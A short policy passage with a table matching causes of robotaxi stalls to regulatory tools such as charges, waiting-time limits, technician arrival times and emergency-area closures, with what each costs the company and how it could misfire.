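### Matching the rule to the cause

If a regulator doesn't know why a company's cars stall, a modest charge is the best place to start, because the company usually knows the cause and can look for the cheapest fix. When the cause is clear, a more specific rule may work faster.

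| Cause of the stall | Best instrument | What the company pays for | How it could misfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stopping threshold is too low | A charge equal to the harm the company doesn't already bear | Delay and danger to other people | Too high a charge makes cars take unjustified risks |
| The software misreads the scene or finds no way through | The same charge, with slower growth if stalls persist | Delay until it improves the software | The company lets cars go without a reliable path |
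| Too few remote assistants | A limit on waiting times, including during surges | More staff | Assistants approve moves without checking them |
| Slow retrieval | Arrival times for technicians and a charge that rises by the minute | Roadside crews and long blockages | Staff take risks just before a deadline |
| The car stops in a lane although it could safely leave | A stricter minimal risk condition | Better fallback software | Damaged cars cross traffic to reach the shoulder |
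| A citywide outage or disaster | Tested emergency plans and temporary limits on service | Planning, spare capacity and lost fares | People who depend on robotaxis can't travel |
| The car enters an emergency scene and gets stuck | Electronic closure of the area and a penalty that starts within minutes | Lost fares and harm to patients | Cars hurry past people on foot |
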